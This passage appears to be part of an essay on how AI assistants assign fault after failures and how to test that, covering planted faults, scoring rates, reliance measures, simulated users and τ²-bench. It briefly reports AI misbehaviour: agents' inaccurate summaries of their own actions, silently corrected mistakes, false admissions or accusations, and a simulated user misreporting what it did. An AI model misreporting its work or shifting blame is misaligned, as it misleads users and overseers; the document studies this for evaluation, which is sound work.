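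> At 14:31 the agent proposed running the deployment script on the live server, and the developer approved it. Neither had checked which version of Compose the server had. The server had only the standalone version, so the new `docker compose` spelling failed and the site was down for 21 minutes.

Neutral wording should still identify who acted. "The environment was deleted" leaves out who deleted it, which is what Amazon and the Financial Times were arguing about.

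A record like this can itself create a moral crumple zone, because it includes the user's approval, with a name and a time, but not decisions made elsewhere. It should therefore also include the model and product versions and who gave the agent its permissions. In the Kiro case, the entry about permissions would have been as important as the one about the deletion. A record with the date and the model would have let a user of Claude Code match a bad session to one of Anthropic's faulty changes.

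The record should also preserve what the user saw when they approved a step. A user can judge much less from "Run deploy.sh?" than from "This will stop the live site and restart it with the new command." It also matters whether they approved that particular step or had given the agent standing permission. Even a specific approval doesn't prove that anyone read the proposal. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

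The software that runs the commands should write the record, because agents' own summaries are often wrong. The user should also be able to keep a copy. The Post Office could accuse people using data from the system they were complaining about, whereas Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

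## Testing whether an assistant signals fault well

Someone deciding whether to buy or release an assistant needs to see many failures whose causes they know for certain, because they can learn little from a single failure, even a well-documented one. The surest way to get such failures is to plant faults deliberately.

### Planting the faults

The tester plants one fault in a task, lets a user and the assistant work on the task, and compares the cause the assistant names with the planted fault. The fault should sometimes come from the assistant, sometimes from the user and sometimes from the environment. For each source, half of the users should start with a correct belief about the disputed detail and half with a wrong one. The table shows the six cases for a machine on which `docker compose` works but `docker-compose` does not.

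| Planted fault | User believes in the space (right) | User believes in the hyphen (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant:** it recommends the hyphen | The user may give up correct knowledge | Both are wrong, so "you were right" would be false |
| **User:** the assistant recommends the space, but the user types the hyphen | A slip that the user will probably recognise | A habit that the assistant has to correct |
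| **Environment:** the user types the space as recommended, but Docker's folder is missing from the path | The user may start to doubt the space | The failure seems to prove that the hyphen was right |

All six cases end in "command not found". Communication faults are harder to plant, because people can disagree about whether the user or the assistant should have asked. A tester can add such cases if several judges independently agree on who should have asked.

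If a test plants an error, it has to put the error in one of the assistant's own earlier messages. Tsui's experiments showed that models correct an error more readily when it appears in the user's message, so putting it there would make the assistant look better than it is. Errors that the same model made in earlier runs are better than invented ones, which can be too easy to recognise.

The tester also has to rule out a second, accidental fault. In *τ²-Bench*, a test of customer support agents, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) define each fault with three kinds of code, which break something, repair it and check the result. Their program confirms that the repairs solve the task and that the task stays unsolved until all of them have run. In the Docker test, correcting the spelling should start the containers in the first two rows and make no difference in the third.

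### Scoring where the assistant puts the fault

Three simple rates describe the assistant's conclusions:

> Correct assignment = faults assigned to the right source ÷ all faults
>
> False-admission rate = faults the assistant wrongly accepted ÷ all faults that were not its own
>
> False-accusation rate = faults it wrongly assigned to the user ÷ all faults that were not the user's

None of these is enough by itself. Suppose a tester plants 100 faults from each source. Assistant A accepts blame for 90 of its own 100 faults, but also for 60 of the user's 100. The table gives invented results for A and a second assistant, B.

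| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted its own faults | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Accepted the user's faults | 60 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Accepted environment faults | 50 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Wrongly accused the user | 14 of 200 | 23 of 200 |
| Assigned the fault correctly | 160 of 300 | 235 of 300 |

A mostly apologises regardless of who is at fault. It is only one and a half times as likely to accept blame when it is at fault as when the user is, so users can learn very little from its apology. B is about nine times as likely. When the user is at fault, A wrongly accepts blame in 55 per cent of cases (110 of 200) and B in 7.5 per cent. B wrongly accuses users a little more often, and a company whose customers are easily discouraged might reasonably decide that this outweighs the benefit.

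How often an admission is correct also depends on how often the assistant is at fault in real use. In this test, A is right in 45 per cent of its admissions and B in 83 per cent. If the assistant caused only a fifth of real failures, and the user and environment caused equal shares of the rest, those figures would fall to 29 and 71 per cent. A tester should therefore report the admission rate separately for each source of failure, so that readers can apply the rates to their own mix of failures.

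An assistant can also avoid false admissions and false accusations by never naming a cause, or by naming every possible one. A test should therefore score "I don't know yet" as a separate answer, and it should not give full marks to a list of three possible causes just because one of them is right. According to Hugging Face, ITBench-AA, which tests how well agents find the root causes of failures in computer systems, deducts points when an agent finds the root cause but adds a symptom or an upstream mechanism. In May 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47 per cent.

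For stated probabilities, the tester can use the Brier score, which measures how far they were from the truth. For each case, it adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each source and the right answer, which is 1 for the true source and 0 for the others:

> Brier score = average over all cases of Σ (stated probability − right answer)²

Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.7 to its own error, 0.1 to the user's and 0.2 to the environment. If the error was its own, the Brier score is 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.14. If it was the user's, the score is 0.7² + 0.9² + 0.2² = 1.34. Giving each source a third always scores 0.67, so an assistant with a higher average than that does worse than one that always gives equal probabilities. The Brier score treats a false admission and a false accusation alike, so it can't replace separate rates for the two.

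### Turning replies into scores

An assistant rarely answers in a form a program can count. Parikh analyses transcripts in three ways, depending on how much interpretation they need. If the prompt restricts the model to a fixed set of answers, a program checks for an exact match. If the model can answer freely, a person defines the behaviours to look for, several language models apply those definitions to every transcript, and a person checks a sample without seeing the models' labels. If an agent can act, the test environment records what it did, and a program compares that record with what the agent reported.

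A fault test needs the assistant's probabilities, its ordinary replies and the record of what it did. The assistant can give the probabilities on a fixed form, filled in on a copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't affect what the user sees. Scoring the ordinary replies requires a written definition of an admission, because an assistant can say "sorry" without admitting fault, or admit fault by saying "that was the old spelling". The record shows whether the assistant ran the check it cites.

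The tester should run each case several times, because a model can answer the same message differently. Using more cases also narrows the margin of error, which for a rate of 60 per cent is about 10 points either way with 100 cases and about 21 points with 20. Parikh also warns that a public test can end up in training data, so a tester who reuses old cases to compare releases should add new ones each time.

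### Measuring what users do with the advice

An assistant may assign every fault correctly and still leave users worse off, for example if its warnings discourage them from following good advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures of whether people follow advice when they should. Each person answers alone, sees the advice and then answers again.

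> Relative self-reliance = initially right users who keep their answer against wrong advice ÷ all initially right users who get wrong advice
>
> Relative AI reliance = initially wrong users who adopt right advice ÷ all initially wrong users who get right advice

The measures leave out cases where the user and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI.

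Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. When the AI gave only its advice, people kept 72 per cent of their correct answers when that advice was wrong, but switched to the AI's correct answer in only 30 per cent of the cases where they had been wrong. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised the rate of switching to correct answers to 39 per cent, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The rate of keeping correct answers hardly changed, at 69 per cent.

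Before they saw the advice, these people picked the right one of two options only about 55 per cent of the time, so many of their right answers were probably lucky guesses. Someone who gives up a lucky guess hasn't lost any knowledge. To measure misplaced self-doubt, the tester needs facts that users know. The tester could, for example, teach them the command beforehand and let them run it successfully a few times.

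### When a warning helps some users and harms others

Suppose a company adds a warning to its assistant's advice and tests it on two groups of 200 people, with these invented results:

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Initially right, kept their answer against wrong advice | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Initially wrong, adopted right advice | 150 of 200 (75%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
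| Ended with the right answer | 270 of 400 | 290 of 400 |

The warning saves 40 right answers and costs 20. If both kinds of error do equal harm, that is a gain. More generally, the warning is worth having in this test if:

> 40 × cost of losing a right answer > 20 × cost of missing right advice

Unlike the test, real use won't have equal groups, because a good assistant gives far more right advice than wrong. Suppose that, in 1,000 real questions, 30 initially right users get wrong advice and 300 initially wrong users get right advice. The warning would then save 6 right answers (20 per cent of 30) but lead 30 users to miss right advice (10 per cent of 300). It is a net gain only if losing a right answer is more than five times as harmful as missing right advice.

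With Docker, the warning might save more time than it wastes. If a user who abandons the right command spends two hours on a needless reinstallation, while a user who rejects good advice loses ten minutes, the warning saves twelve hours and wastes five. With a failing disk, rejecting good advice is the worse mistake, because a user who doesn't copy the drive first may lose every file on it. A warning that made people doubt that advice would do harm.

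*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise judges reliance by what people gain or lose from their decisions rather than by how often they accept advice. In its analysis of an earlier hotel-review experiment, telling people how accurate the AI was worked better than showing them a heatmap of the text. It helped them tell whether they or the AI was likely to do better on a given case.

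Real experiments have also found this trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who were initially wrong were more likely to adopt right advice when explanations included examples than when explanations only pointed out features. But people who were initially right were less likely to resist wrong advice when explanations included examples than when they got no explanation. Estimates of the benefit ranged from about 0 to 33 per cent, and estimates of the harm from 1 to 25 per cent, so it's unclear from the study which was larger.

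A combined score can improve even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (38 per cent) than without them (40 per cent).

### Confidence now and behaviour next week

A user can keep the right answer but become less sure of it, which the two reliance measures would miss. The tester should ask about the specific item, such as "How sure are you, from 0 to 100, that the command has a space?" A general question about confidence in Docker or in the assistant would be too vague. Users should answer before the advice, after the failure and at the end. If someone's confidence drops from 90 to 50 when the command fails and is still only 55 at the end, the assistant has fixed the containers but restored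 little of the user's confidence.

The last part of the test takes place a week or so later, without the assistant. The user gets a new machine and has to start the containers, and the tester records the first command the user types. If that command fails because of a planted path problem, the tester can also see whether the user checks the path or reinstalls Docker.

This part needs a comparison group that learned the command at the same time but never used the assistant, because people forget things anyway. Suppose 85 of 100 people in that group type the space first, compared with 82 of 100 who used an assistant that named its mistake and 60 of 100 who used one that silently corrected it. The silent correction would then have done lasting damage that neither a satisfaction survey nor a check of the containers could detect.

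### Who should play the user

Most automated tests use a second language model to play the user. This is repeatable and cheap. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, put the cost of one good simulated user at less than two cents per conversation. But these models still behave too much like assistants.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model playing a confused mathematics student with real students. The real students showed a misunderstanding in 21.5 per cent of their messages, and the simulated ones in 3.6 per cent. The simulated students also asked clarifying questions twice as often. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity in a more user-like direction. At the strongest setting, misunderstandings rose to 18.9 per cent, but outright mistakes rose to 24.7 per cent, compared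 with 9.7 per cent for real students.

Simulated users also rarely give up. Jeong and colleagues had models read 735 conversations that real people had abandoned and predict when the person would leave. GPT 5.4 predicted a departure in only 26 per cent of them. A fault test with simulated users may therefore miss cases where a false accusation would drive a real person away.

Simulated users are also too polite. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators do the same 165 airline and shopping tasks with the same agent. The simulators used less accusatory language and volunteered more information. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. A test that relied on simulators could therefore understate how often an assistant admits to faults that weren't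 its own, because it would seldom face an angry user who was wrong.

Simulated users can underestimate an agent as well as overestimate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded with 31 per cent of the American participants on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, and with 39 per cent on tasks it had completed 60 per cent of the time. It succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39 per cent) than with speakers of Standard American English (51 per cent), and the simulator predicted its results less accurately for the first group. A fault test should include speakers of different dialects, because an assistant that misunderstands someone may also blame them for the misunderstanding.

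A simulated user that misreports its own actions is a particular problem in a test with planted faults, because it adds a fault the tester didn't plant and makes the answer key wrong. Jain and Sandhu describe one that said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. The tester can catch this by comparing the simulated user's statements with the record of its actions, and can discard or relabel the conversation if they differ.

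Recruited participants misunderstand, get annoyed and leave without being told to, but they have little at stake. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each right answer, and nobody's own computer was at risk. A tester can raise the stakes somewhat by having people spend an hour on a small project before it breaks, and by paying a bonus for finishing it. Planting false advice also involves deception. Jones and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study required some deception, and promised a full explanation afterwards. In a fault test, that explanation should include the correct command, and it has to wait until after the one-week follow-up.

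Logs of ordinary use cover situations with real stakes, but searching them for complaints finds only the errors that users noticed and contested, so it misses almost all cases where users wrongly doubted themselves. Sampling failures at random reduces this problem, but doesn't show what users believed at the start.

Simulated or scripted users are good enough for comparing how many versions of an assistant assign fault, provided the tester checks what those users did. Reliance and confidence have to be tested with human participants, because those measures describe people. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and level of difficulty, and reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same.

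### What τ²-bench measures and leaves out

The best-known test of joint troubleshooting is the telecom part of τ²-bench, which the customer service company Sierra published in June 2025. A simulated customer has no signal, no mobile data or no way to send picture messages. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can operate the simulated phone. To fix the problem, the agent might have to enable roaming on the account and talk the customer through turning off airplane mode.

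Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 such tasks by combining small faults, and chose 114 for the standard test. Some customers are comfortable with phones, while others are anxious and confused by technical terms. GPT-4.1 solved 34 per cent of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 per cent. When the agent could operate the phone itself, scores rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in guiding the customer.

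Current models score close to the maximum on τ²-Bench Telecom. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists two models at 99.1 per cent, and the one in first place, JT-35B-Flash, is small by current standards. The test can therefore no longer separate good agents from each other. Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. When Jain and Sandhu changed only that model, the same agent's telecom score varied from 83 to 97 per cent. In 39.7 per cent of the telecom conversations, the agent passed although the customer had broken its instructions, often by giving information before the agent asked for it. Another language model judged these breaches, and one person checked only a sample.

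The telecom test checks only whether the phone and account end up in the right state, so a score of 99 per cent doesn't show how the agent assigns fault. An agent that accused the customer of breaking the phone, or apologised for a setting it had never touched, would pass if the phone worked in the end. All the planted faults are in the phone or the account from the start, so none is a wrong instruction from the agent. The test also doesn't record what the customer believed before or after, and Barres and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly model the gap in knowledge between an expert and a novice.

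In March 2026, Sierra released a successor, *τ³-Bench*, which corrects errors that outside auditors found in the older tasks and adds voice calls and a harder set of banking tasks. The banking tasks are scored on whether the agent makes the right changes to a database, so they don't measure fault assignment either.

A tester could still build a fault test from the telecom tasks, because the simulated phone provides a known cause and a record of every action. The software can also score statements about a conversation, such as whether the agent diagnosed the cause, though the telecom tasks don't use this feature. The tester would have to add wrong instructions to some of the agent's earlier messages, give each customer an initial belief, and ask the agent for its probabilities at the end.
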